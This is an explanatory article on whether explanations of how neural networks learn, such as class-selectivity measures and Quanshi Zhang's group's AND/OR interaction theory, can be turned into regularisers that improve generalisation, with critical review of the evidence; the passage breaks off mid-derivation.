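# Using explanations of how neural networks learn to train them better

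## What is an explanation of how a network learns, and how could it improve training?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those numbers from examples. Of the many explanations of neural networks, some identify the parts of a photograph that led a trained network to label it "cat", and others describe the order in which a language model learns rules of grammar during training. Fewer studies try to use such explanations to change training so that the network performs better on data it has never seen. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that engineers still rely largely on methods they found by trial and error, although theory has begun to guide a few choices, such as how to divide computing power between model size and data.

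### Loss, held-out data and regularisers

Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (the list of slopes, one per weight) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each step normally uses a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. Simon and colleagues point out that a researcher can record every weight, gradient and internal activation at every step. The process is still hard to explain because a great many numbers change together, and their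 changes depend on one another, on the data and on settings such as η.

A low training loss shows only that the network fits the training examples, and a large network can fit them by memorising. Researchers therefore hold back a validation set for choosing settings and a test set for a final measurement. A network overfits when it learns features that give the right answer on the training examples but fail on new examples from the same source. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, define the generalisation gap as the error rate on the source as a whole minus the error rate on the training set. A network with a smaller gap can still be worse. For example, a network that scores 80% on both training and held-out data has no gap, but it is less accurate than one that scores 100% on training data and 90% on held-out data.

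Held-out data from the same source cannot reveal every failure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. Location was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations that matter. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals and poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, sometimes from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia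 from how common it was there.

Large models still learn shortcuts, as the small networks of 2020 did. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) assembled 124 misleading patterns and tested 15 large models that answer questions about images; even the strongest often relied on the patterns. Extra training on synthetic examples helped the models handle misleading patterns they had not seen before, but lowered their overall performance somewhat. Exposing a shortcut requires a shifted test, whose data differ from the training data in a known way. A method can improve results on such a test without improving them on ordinary held-out data, or the reverse.

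Many different settings of the weights fit the same training data equally well, and they generalise differently. A regulariser is a term or procedure that favours some of them over others. In its simplest form it enters the loss as an addition:

total loss = task loss + λR

R measures a property the researcher wants to reduce, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In weight decay, the most common regulariser, R grows with the size of the weights. The penalty has no effect when λ = 0, but when λ is very large the optimiser reduces R at the expense of the task. Researchers need trial runs to choose λ, and the number they do affects how good a method looks.

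### Two kinds of explanation

An explanation can supply R in this formula, and what it contributes depends on the question it answers. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training, distinguishes asking why a model gave a certain output on a certain input from asking why the model developed that behaviour. An answer to the first question describes one fixed set of weights, while an answer to the second describes learning dynamics, or how weights, outputs and internal patterns change over training, and may hold for every network that the same procedure produces. Naomi Saphra, one of the paper's co-authors, says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that most researchers try to find out how a model works, whereas she wants to know why it works that way.

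Most explanation penalties use the first kind. A typical one computes an attribution, a score for how much each part of an input contributed to the network's output, and penalises the network when the scores fall on parts that a person has marked as irrelevant. The training program recomputes the scores at each step from the current weights. Even thousands of these scores don't explain how the network learns, because the penalty doesn't depend on when a feature appeared, what it displaced or where training is heading. If such a penalty works, that is evidence that explaining a network's decisions is useful, but little evidence that explaining how it learned would be.

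Research on class-selective neurons shows the two kinds applied to the same property. A neuron is class-selective if it responds strongly to one class of image, cats for instance, and weakly to the rest. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, scored each neuron with the index

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. μ_max is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others, so the index runs from 0 for a neuron that treats all classes alike to 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. The average index over the network served as R. On ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers, and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced collection of photographs, the best penalty strength raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60% while average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22.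 On CIFAR10, an easier set of small photographs, the same penalty cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 in a ResNet20 without changing accuracy, and brought no gain. None of this required a theory of how selectivity arises.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked ResNet-50 as it trained on the full ImageNet collection. The class selectivity of neurons in its early and middle layers rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell over the next few. They speculate that a network behaves almost like a linear function at the start, so all its layers can settle on the same crude class detectors and the later layers can use those in the earlier ones. To test whether the spike mattered, they applied a strong penalty on selectivity at different times. Applying it from the very start of training lowered accuracy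 throughout. When the penalty began at epoch 5, the network did almost as well as one without any penalty, and starting points between epochs 1 and 5 gave similar results. Increasing selectivity in the early epochs did not help.

The account of learning dynamics showed when a penalty does harm, but it did not produce a better network on ImageNet. The gain on Tiny ImageNet came three years earlier, from a measurement that did not track how the network changed during training. Saphra tells Quanta Magazine that preventing selective neurons from developing improves performance. That claim is broader than the experiments support, since Leavitt and Morcos found the improvement on Tiny ImageNet but not on CIFAR10.

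In other cases, the account of learning came before the regulariser. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Lyle found that networks gradually lose the ability to fit new targets during training, called this "capacity loss", and proposed a regulariser to counter it.

### Prediction, intervention and design

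Biderman and colleagues propose three abilities as signs that researchers are acquiring a real theory of training, each harder than the one before. Predicting training means forecasting a property of the model before the run ends, and ideally before it starts. Researchers can already do this for one property, the loss of large language models, using scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and computing budget. Intervening means recognising during a run that it is heading towards a bad outcome and redirecting it, for example by changing the data once a model begins to memorise sensitive text. Designing means choosing the desired properties in advance and constructing a procedure that reliably produces them. This is still far off, as an open problem in the paper shows. No known training method produces an image generator that shows women in each profession as often as official labour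 statistics record them, and matching the training data to those statistics is not enough.

Explanation penalties don't fit this ladder well. They are interventions, but researchers usually apply them from the first training step without forecasting how the run would otherwise go, and so skip the ability that is supposed to come first. This makes it especially relevant that Biderman and colleagues call the abilities necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding. A researcher could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by searching through enough configurations, without knowing why either works. A penalty could likewise raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the explanation offered for it.

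Biderman and colleagues also answer four opposing views. The first is that nobody needs a theory as long as experiments and benchmarks keep producing better systems. They accept that current practice succeeds, but argue that without a predictive theory, its fixes do not carry over reliably and success at one scale is a limited guide to the next. The second is that networks are too complex, or training too random, for any theory to be possible. They reply that partial regularities such as scaling laws already yield predictions, and that researchers in thermodynamics and genetics used statistical tools to make progress on random processes. The third is that the research itself should be handed over to AI systems. They object that producing models nobody understands more quickly would give neither prediction nor control. The fourth, held by some safety researchers, is that fixes after training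 cannot wait for deeper understanding. Biderman and colleagues agree that such fixes are often necessary and want a science of training to supplement them.

The engineering view is the most relevant to regularisers, and the reply to it is weaker here than elsewhere. The reply gives a reason to expect that understanding will be useful later, but someone choosing today between a penalty built on an explanation and ordinary weight decay can try each. If they score the same, the explanation has not improved accuracy.

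### What a diagnosis has to get right

A diagnosis is a measured account of what a network is learning, or of why it generalises well or badly. For a diagnosis to improve training, four conditions have to hold:

1. Researchers can measure the quantity during training without using the test data.
2. Changing the quantity changes generalisation.
3. The penalty works by the intended route, through that quantity and not through a side effect.
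4. The gain exceeds that of an ordinary regulariser tuned with equal effort.

Requiring a measurement rules out a good deal. Jiang and colleagues require that a measure of this sort have no access even to a validation set, since a quantity computed from held-out errors would predict held-out errors trivially. A penalty term must also be differentiable, so that gradient descent can act on it, and quick enough to compute repeatedly. Leavitt and Morcos chose their index partly because it is differentiable, and they computed it on each minibatch during training. Test data can still influence the result through the choice of the penalty strength, λ. Their 53.60% is the highest point on a curve of test accuracies, so it overstates the method's performance, though probably only a little, because every penalty strength they examined from 0.1 to 2.5 beat the unpenalised network.

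Evidence that a quantity affects generalisation is harder to get. A correlation is not enough, because a setting such as batch size may change both the quantity and the generalisation gap, even if the quantity has no effect on the gap. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and compared over 40 measures, using a rank correlation on which 1 means perfect agreement with the gap. They computed it across all the networks together and again within groups of networks that differed in only one setting. To show why the grouping matters, they describe a hypothetical measure that tracks a network's depth perfectly and otherwise guesses at random. It would score 0.362 across all the networks but only 0.11 with the grouping.

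Some popular measures are also unstable. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and recorded the path norm, a quantity built from the products of weights along every route through the network. With the common optimiser Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the norm was near 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, it was between 100,000 and a million, yet test error barely changed. A quantity that can change so much with so little effect on performance is a poor target for a penalty, even if it correlates well with the gap under one training recipe.

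The natural experiment is to add a term to the loss that penalises the quantity. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why a failure would be inconclusive. The added term may make the loss harder to minimise, so that the quantity never really falls, or gradient descent may already be keeping the quantity low, so that the penalty has no further effect. It helps to test a reward as well as a penalty. When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity instead of penalising it, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet dropped even at the weakest setting they tried. This makes it less likely that just any disturbance of that size would have helped.

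A penalty can also lower the measured number without changing the underlying property. Class information could disappear from single neurons but remain in combinations of them, so the index would fall while the network stayed as selective as before. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combination of activations with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. A penalty on weight size is easier to lower in this way. If a network's output does not depend on the overall scale of its weights, an optimiser can reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights, without changing any predictions.

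Even if the property changes, the gain may have another cause. Every penalty restrains the network to some degree, and restraint alone often reduces overfitting. To test for this, the researcher replaces the meaningful target with a random or irrelevant one and keeps everything else the same. If accuracy rises just as much in this random-explanation control, the content of the explanation did not produce the gain.

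The last comparison is with an ordinary regulariser, and it is the easiest to make unfairly. The main result on Tiny ImageNet compares the selectivity penalty with no penalty, which leaves open whether more weight decay would have produced the same two-point gain. Research on optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, shows how much a weak baseline can distort a comparison, although it concerns training speed rather than generalisation. Claimed training speeds for new language-model optimisers range from 1.4 to 2 times that of AdamW, the standard choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. The best rivals were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Correcting the learning rate alone in one widely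 copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many of the new methods had claimed.

Wen and colleagues also found that giving every method identical settings is no fairer. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for one optimiser, Lion, and about 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value handicaps at least one of them. A comparison is unfair in the same way if researchers add an explanation penalty to an existing recipe and try ten values of λ, but leave the baseline's weight decay unchanged. A fair comparison would also allow ten runs for tuning the baseline.

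## What changes inside a network when it starts to overfit?

A widening gap between training loss and held-out loss is a sign that a network is overfitting, but it does not show which patterns the network is learning. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has the most developed account, which by the group's own count filled more than 30 papers by 2024. The group breaks a network's output into contributions from combinations of input parts, such as a dog's nose, tongue and cheek. It argues that a network starts to overfit when it begins to rely on combinations of many parts.

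### Interactions between parts of an input

The method starts with n parts of one input, usually patches of an image or words of a sentence. Researchers mask a part by replacing it with a fixed baseline value, such as zero or an average colour. Each part is either visible or masked, so the input has 2ⁿ versions. Let v(T) be the network's output when only the parts in the set T are visible. For a classifier, this output is usually log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

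The AND interaction of a set S is the part of the output that appears only when every member of S is visible:

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

Here |S| is the number of parts in S, and the sum runs over all subsets of S, including S itself and the empty set. The alternating signs remove the effects already counted in smaller subsets. Suppose an input has two parts, a and b, with v(none) = 0, v(a) = 1, v(b) = 1 and v(a,b) = 5. The interaction of the pair is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. Each part alone adds 1, the two together add a further 3, and these three effects sum to the full output of 5. The four words in "raining cats and dogs" have a joint effect of this kind, because masking any of them removes the meaning "heavy rain".

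An OR interaction appears when at least one member of S is visible. With N for the set of all parts, its formula is

I_or(S) = −Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T)

Suppose a film review contains the words "disappointing" and "uninspiring", and either one is enough to raise the output for "negative" from 0 to 2. Describing this with AND interactions takes three numbers: 2 for each word and −2 for the pair. A single OR interaction of 2 describes the same output.

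Most outputs mix AND and OR interactions, so the group divides each v(T) into an AND share, ½v(T) + γ_T, and an OR share, ½v(T) − γ_T. An optimiser chooses the numbers γ_T to make the total size of all the effects as small as it can. Another criterion could produce a different list of effects. The group measures an interaction's complexity by its order, which is the number of parts in S.

### How short the list can be

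The sum of all the interactions exactly reproduces the network's output on all 2ⁿ versions. Because this is true of any function, even a random one, the evidence about what a network has learned comes from how few interactions are enough, not from the exact match.

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) tested this on image classifiers, a classifier of 3D shapes and language models with up to 14 billion weights. An input divided into ten parts has 2,048 possible effects, counting AND and OR separately. Only 10 to 79 of them per input were large enough to matter, depending on the model. The 100 largest reproduced the outputs on the masked versions with an R² of about 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. Larger models did not need noticeably more effects than smaller ones.

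Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give conditions under which the list of interactions must be short. The network's high-order derivatives with respect to the input must be zero, which excludes the most complex interactions. Its confidence must also rise as less of the input is hidden, and must not collapse when some of it is hidden. The 2026 paper replaces these conditions with two milder ones. The average output must rise steadily as more parts of the input become visible, and the rise must be smooth. The paper's bound on the length of the list also depends on how far positive and negative effects cancel out, which the authors measured instead of deriving.

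Both proofs concern well-trained networks, but the account of overfitting starts with an untrained one. There is no reason to expect an untrained network to become more confident as more of a picture appears. Its interactions still sum to its output, but there is no guarantee that a few of them are enough to account for it.

### Two phases of training

In *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tracked interactions through training in networks for images, text and 3D shapes. Before training, medium-order interactions dominated because there are more possible sets of medium size. Ten parts form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one, so if random weights give every set a random effect of similar size, the medium orders add up to the most. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions shrank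 and low-order ones grew. In the second phase, the network learned interactions of gradually increasing order.

Zhang, Ren and Lou found the same progression in VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, which they trained on Tiny ImageNet for 256 epochs. They measured its interactions on 200 validation images, one from each class. After 8 epochs, most of the strength was in first- and second-order interactions. Later in training, as the network overfitted, the medium and high orders grew steadily. The researchers divided each epoch's strengths by their average over all orders to cancel the general growth of the outputs, so low-order interactions may have kept growing in absolute terms even as their share fell.

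Zhang, Lin and colleagues also report that the second phase begins just as the gap between training and test loss starts to widen. This is partly by construction, because they defined the boundary between the phases as the epoch at which the gap began to grow. But that definition did not determine which interactions the networks would contain at that point, and in most of the networks only the lowest orders remained just before it. Test accuracy kept rising during the second phase, as the networks learned useful and useless patterns together. Stopping training at the first sign of complex interactions would therefore result in lower accuracy.

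### Why complex interactions come late

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the order of events mathematically. It describes a network's behaviour on one input as a weighted sum of switches, one for each set T of input parts. Each switch is 1 when all the parts in T are visible and 0 otherwise, and its weight w_T is the interaction effect. In this description, training is a linear regression whose weights approach their values in the finished network.

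The proof next adds noise. If the network's outputs contain random noise with variance σ², an interaction of order |T| contains noise with variance 2^|T|σ², because its formula adds up 2^|T| noisy outputs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues assume that the switches are noisy to the same degree, that the noise in one switch is independent of the noise in the others, and that σ² shrinks as training proceeds. The best weights at a given noise level are then those that minimise

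average over S of (y_S − Σ_{T⊆S} w_T)² + σ² Σ_T 2^|T| w_T²

where y_S is the finished network's output when only S is visible. The second term works like a weight decay that doubles with every order, so a sixth-order interaction pays 32 times the penalty of a first-order one of the same size. While σ² is large, this suppresses complex interactions most. As σ² falls, they return, and at σ² = 0 every weight equals its value in the finished network.

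The predicted distributions closely matched the measured ones in image, text and 3D networks. But the calculation starts from the finished network's interactions, so it cannot forecast a run that is still under way. It also uses a value of σ² chosen separately for each epoch to give the best match. Reproducing a whole distribution over the orders with one free number per epoch is a real success, but a smaller one than predicting when complex interactions will appear. The theory treats the first phase more loosely, as the removal of random starting patterns on the way to the high-noise solution.

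The regression uses no test data. It gives a reason why networks learn complex interactions late, but that reason would apply even if the interactions were correct. For example, a network would also be late to learn a task's true rule if that rule combined six parts. The claim that complex interactions generalise badly therefore needs support from separate measurements.

### Which interactions carry over to new data

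In earlier measurements, following *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023), Zhang, Lin and colleagues averaged the interactions over a class's training images and, separately, over its test images, then computed the overlap between the two averages. In four image classifiers, the overlap shrank as the order of the interactions rose. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) reports the same decline.

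He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN*, introduced a test of whether an individual interaction generalises. They train a second network on the test examples and examine both networks on the same input. An interaction in the first network counts as generalisable if it is also large in the second and pushes the output in the same direction, because the second network can only have learned it from data the first never saw.

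Zhang, Ren and Lou applied this test to VGG-16. They split the Tiny ImageNet training set into two equal halves and trained one network on each, so "test data" means the other half. More than 70% of the first-order effect was generalisable, compared with 32.75% of the sixth-order effect. Across all orders, 42.7% of the positive effect (the part that raises the score of the correct class) and 31.6% of the negative effect were generalisable.

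By this measure, more than half of what the network used did not carry over, even among the effects that favoured the right answer. Nearly a third of the sixth-order effect did carry over, so removing every sixth-order interaction would discard some useful patterns. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* that their theory describes a general trend and cannot predict whether a particular interaction will generalise. They also find that the total strength of non-generalisable interactions peaks at the middle orders and falls at the highest, so the harmful patterns are not concentrated among the most complex interactions.

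He and colleagues used their test to divide training into three phases. In the first, the network loses interactions that don't generalise and learns a few simple ones that do. In the second, it learns more complex interactions that generalise less well, so the test loss falls more and more slowly. In the third, almost none of the new interactions generalise, the gap keeps widening, and the test loss may start to rise. The second and third phases together correspond to the second phase of the 2024 account. The finer division is more useful for training because it separates the period when complex interactions still help somewhat from the period when they help very little.

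Noise could account for part of the drop from 70% to 33%. By the group's formula, random noise in the outputs produces 32 times as much variance in a sixth-order interaction as in a first-order one. Two networks that differ only by chance will therefore disagree more at high orders. The group's extraction method can absorb noise of up to 2% of the difference between the outputs on the full and the fully masked input, but two networks with different random starting weights can differ by much more.

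A control experiment that trained two networks on the same half of the data from different random starts, and measured their agreement at each order, would separate the explanations. If agreement fell just as steeply at higher orders, the figures would reflect chance differences between networks and not a failure to generalise. The 2026 paper's comparisons between pairs of language models fit either explanation. Those models also shared first- and second-order interactions most often, although neither model stood in for test data.

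### Do complex interactions cause overfitting?

He et al. call the learning of non-generalisable interactions the "direct cause" of the gap between training and test loss. In one sense this only restates the gap, because the interactions sum to the output, so any difference between outputs on training and test images must also appear as a difference between interactions. To show a cause in the stronger sense, researchers would have to prevent a network from learning these interactions without changing the rest of its training, and find that the gap shrinks.

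The curves over time cannot replace such an experiment, because anything that grows late in training will rise alongside the gap. A comparison across many networks, like that of Jiang and colleagues, would at least show whether networks with more complex interactions also have larger gaps.

Some experiments do intervene in the network or its data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave 0.17% of the training images wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising individual examples. Their network used interactions of much higher order for these images than for correctly labelled ones. This is good evidence that memorising produces complex interactions, but it doesn't show whether suppressing them would prevent memorising, since the network might memorise in some other way.

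Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the weights of trained networks and, in a second experiment, made small, deliberately misleading changes to the input images. In both cases the new interactions were mostly of medium order, as they were when the researchers kept training the networks until they overfitted. This similarity supports their description of overfitted patterns as noise-like, but it is weak evidence of a common origin, because random effects spread evenly over all sets would also be mostly of medium order, for the counting reason given above.

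*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) studies pruning, the removal of weights from a trained network to make it smaller. It uses a second network trained on test samples to identify the generalisable interactions, and finds them mainly at low orders. Light pruning affected neither these interactions nor performance, while heavy pruning reduced both. The paper concludes that losing generalisable interactions is a primary factor in the decline in performance. But heavy pruning damages many things at once, and the experiment concerns the loss of generalisable interactions, not the removal of non-generalisable ones.

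This work provides the measurement required by the four conditions for a useful diagnosis, but it has not yet shown that changing the measured quantity changes generalisation.

### Ten patches and a choice of mask

Calculating interactions exactly takes a lot of computation because each added part doubles the number of versions of an image that the network has to process. Ten parts require 1,024 versions, and 25 parts require 33,554,432, which Zhang, Ren and Lou call intractable. To check their smoothness condition on a grid of 25 image blocks, they merged neighbouring blocks into 13 parts, which still required 8,192 versions. Training with a penalty on interactions would require repeating the calculation at every step. With minibatches of 128 images, the size they used for VGG-16, an exact calculation with ten parts would take about 131,000 passes through the network per step instead of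 128.

The limit on the number of parts also affects what "order" means. In the 2026 image experiments, the ten parts were the blocks with the strongest activation, and the other 15 blocks stayed visible throughout. Ren, Zhang and colleagues list a property of the formula by which effects involving permanently visible parts are added to the interactions among the masked parts. If a network responds to one chosen block only in combination with three visible ones, the method records a first-order interaction even though four blocks are involved. Epochs can still be compared as long as the choice of blocks stays the same, but an interaction that is simple among the ten selected blocks may also depend on the visible ones.

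Every number also depends on the mask. A network's output on an image with blank patches reflects how it handles blank patches as well as what it has learned about the object, and changing the baseline value that fills the patches changes the interactions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues replaced image features with zeros, Cheng and colleagues used the average colour, and Zhang, Ren and Lou used a fixed vector of feature values. Low orders appeared first and higher orders later with all of these, so this broad pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one mask. The percentages are less certain, because a figure such as 32.75% comes from one architecture, one dataset, one way of masking and one threshold for what counts as a large effect. The group has also worked on the masking problem by learning the baseline value that best represents an absent part.

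Another drawback of the test for generalisable interactions is that it requires a second network trained on data that the first has not used. This is acceptable for studying a finished network, but if a training method used the second network to decide which interactions to suppress, the held-out data could no longer provide an unbiased test. When the second network uses half of the training set, as in the 2026 experiment, the fair comparison is with an ordinary network trained on both halves, because doubling the data might help more than any penalty.

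### What the critics and the group concede

These tests come largely from Zhang's own group, and independent replications would be stronger evidence. In its papers, the group responds to outside critics who object to after-the-fact explanations in general. Ren, Zhang and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who warned that inaccurate explanations of this sort do harm in high-stakes decisions. They also accept a more basic objection, that a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same patterns to reach them.

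They reply that interactions have properties an arbitrary imitation would lack. A few interactions are enough to match the network's outputs under every mask, and the same interactions recur across inputs, favouring the same class each time. Li and Zhang (2023) tested this in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* because they saw no solid guarantee that interactions represent meaningful concepts. They found interactions in well-trained networks to be sparse, transferable between samples, useful for telling classes apart, and "partially aligned with human intuition". The 2026 paper also measures recurrence. In a network that recognises glasses in photographs of faces, a dictionary of 100 common interactions covered 83.0% of the large interactions in an average image. For motorbikes in a 3D classifier, the figure was 68.7%.

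Recurrence makes interactions less likely to be artefacts of the fitting, but it does not show that they are the network's actual steps of reasoning. Zhang, Ren and Lou acknowledge that AND-OR interactions are not the only possible representation of what a network has learned, and that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. This may not matter for a regulariser, because a penalty can work through any quantity that reliably separates good solutions from bad ones, but it does matter for the claim that the penalty works because researchers have understood the network.

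### From measuring to tuning

Ren, Zhang and colleagues propose tracking the order of the interactions for each training example and treating a rise as a sign that the network is overfitting that example. Researchers could then remove the example, or stop training early on a few hard ones. This would take less computation than a penalty, since they could measure a sample of images every few epochs. Ren, Zhang and colleagues list the idea among their paper's practical implications, as something the findings "may" help with. They tested the theory of the two phases but not this use of it.

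In their abstract, Zhang, Ren and Lou go further and mention the "potential" of communicative learning, in which people would inspect a network's interactions and tune them directly, alongside ordinary training on examples. The paper's experiments don't test this. They measure networks that the researchers trained in the usual way or obtained already trained, and none changes an interaction to see whether accuracy improves. The group has altered interactions through the loss function in other work, including *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), using a different measure based on pairs of input parts.

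## Does discouraging the patterns that generalise poorly make a network better?

Quanshi Zhang's group has used interactions in the loss function in two ways. It first derived a penalty from an explanation of dropout, a regulariser that sets a random share of a network's internal units to zero at each training step. It later trained networks to favour simple or complex interactions, and compared their fit to the training data, their generalisation gaps and their resistance to attacks.

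### A penalty derived from dropout

The inventors of dropout thought it worked by preventing units from depending too much on one another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, turned this idea into a measurable quantity. Take two units, i and j, and a set S of other units, which serves as their context. If v(S) is the network's output when only the units in S are active, the joint effect of the pair in that context is

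Δv(i,j,S) = v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S)

The joint effect is zero if each unit adds the same amount whether or not the other is active. The interaction I(i,j) is the average of Δv over all contexts, with equal weight for each context size.

The joint effect in a context is a sum of smaller effects, each from a pattern made up of the pair and some units of S. Removing any of its units disables a pattern, so dropout affects large patterns most. When five of ten context units survive, the number of patterns with one extra unit falls from 10 to 5, but the number with three extra units falls from 120 to 10. The proof that the whole interaction shrinks also has to assume that most of these effects have the same sign. If they had opposite signs, removing some could make the sum larger.

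To connect interactions with overfitting, Zhang and colleagues gave 5% of the training images wrong labels and trained networks until they had memorised them. Interactions were stronger on the mislabelled images than on the correctly labelled ones, by about 12% on Tiny ImageNet, 68% on handwritten digits and 81% on photographs of celebrities' faces. Like the group's later experiment with wrong labels, this one shows that memorising and strong interactions go together, but here the researchers also tried suppressing the interactions.

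Their interaction loss adds λ times the average size of I(i,j) to the ordinary loss. Computing that average exactly would take far too long, so at each step the program picks two random groups of units, A and B, each containing 5% of a layer, along with a random context S. It then penalises the square of their joint effect, Δv(A,B,S)². Squaring makes the penalty stricter than one based on I(i,j), because positive effects in some contexts can no longer cancel negative ones in others. The penalty would be zero only if there were no joint effects in any context. The later layers would then simply add up separate contributions from the units, which is too simple for most tasks.

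### How the interaction loss compares with dropout

Zhang and colleagues tested the loss on small training sets, because networks trained on the full sets didn't overfit much. They used 10% of the CIFAR10 images, 10% of the images from ten Tiny ImageNet classes, and 1% of the face photographs, which the networks classified by gender. They also trained BERT, a language model, to classify sentiment as positive or negative, using 10% of the SST-2 dataset. The table gives test accuracy for six of their twelve comparisons.

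| Network and data | No penalty | Dropout, rate 0.5 | Best interaction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 66.2% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR10 | 61.9% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 48.8% | 47.4% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19, Tiny ImageNet | 37.6% | 32.6% | 45.2% |
| VGG-16, faces | 93.7% | 92.4% | 94.6% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.0% |

The best interaction loss beat both alternatives in all twelve comparisons, but the comparison favours it because the last column gives the highest test accuracy among four or five penalty strengths, whereas dropout had only one rate. Chance also matters more on Tiny ImageNet, where ten classes have only 500 validation images in total, so the sampling error on each accuracy is about two percentage points.

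Zhang and colleagues varied the rate and position of dropout in AlexNet and VGG-11 on CIFAR10. None of the five rates raised AlexNet's accuracy above 67.5% or improved VGG-11. Moving dropout from a convolutional layer to just before AlexNet's first fully connected layer raised accuracy to 69.4%, which leaves the interaction loss only 0.6 points ahead. No position helped VGG-11, where the interaction loss stayed more than four points ahead. Dropout is a weak baseline for the ResNets because it is known to work badly with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from each minibatch. The comparisons do not include weight decay.

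The same experiments cast doubt on the explanation of dropout. In AlexNet, raising the dropout rate to 0.9 cut the strength of interactions from 21.73 to 3.93 (in ten-millionths of the network's output range), but accuracy fell to 57.0%. An interaction loss with λ = 50 cut it more, to 1.40, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. A high dropout rate must therefore harm accuracy in some way that interaction strength doesn't capture. In VGG-11, ordinary dropout slightly weakened interactions and slightly lowered accuracy. The interaction loss may be a good regulariser even if this account of dropout is incomplete.

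The loss penalises joint effects in contexts of every size, so these results also don't show that complex patterns in particular are harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the interaction strength came from small contexts, and that both dropout and their loss suppressed it there. To find out whether complexity matters, researchers need a penalty that treats small and large contexts differently.

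### Pairs in small and large contexts

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, built such a penalty, and *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, an extended version from December 2025, added further tests. Both papers work with parts of the input, such as image patches, instead of internal units. For parts i and j, the interaction at context order m is

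I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) = average of Δv(i,j,S) over all contexts S containing exactly m parts

Apart from the pair, almost all of the image is masked at a low context order and visible at a high one. For each order, the researchers averaged the size of I⁽ᵐ⁾ over many pairs and images, then divided by the average over all orders.

The result was a U-shaped curve, with interactions usually strong when fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the parts were visible, and weak when about half were. Deng and colleagues found this in image classifiers and in networks for tabular data. The 2025 version extends the finding to transformers for images and text and to classifiers of 3D shapes, and calls it the interaction bottleneck. The U-shape was present by epoch 10 and lasted until the end of training.

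Both papers explain the dip by the number of possible contexts. A pair in an input of n parts has C(n−2, m) different contexts of size m, and this number is largest in the middle. If the gradients from different contexts are independent and average to zero, they increasingly cancel as more of them enter the average. The strength with which training acts on order m is then proportional to

(n − m − 1) / (n(n − 1)) × 1 / √C(n−2, m)

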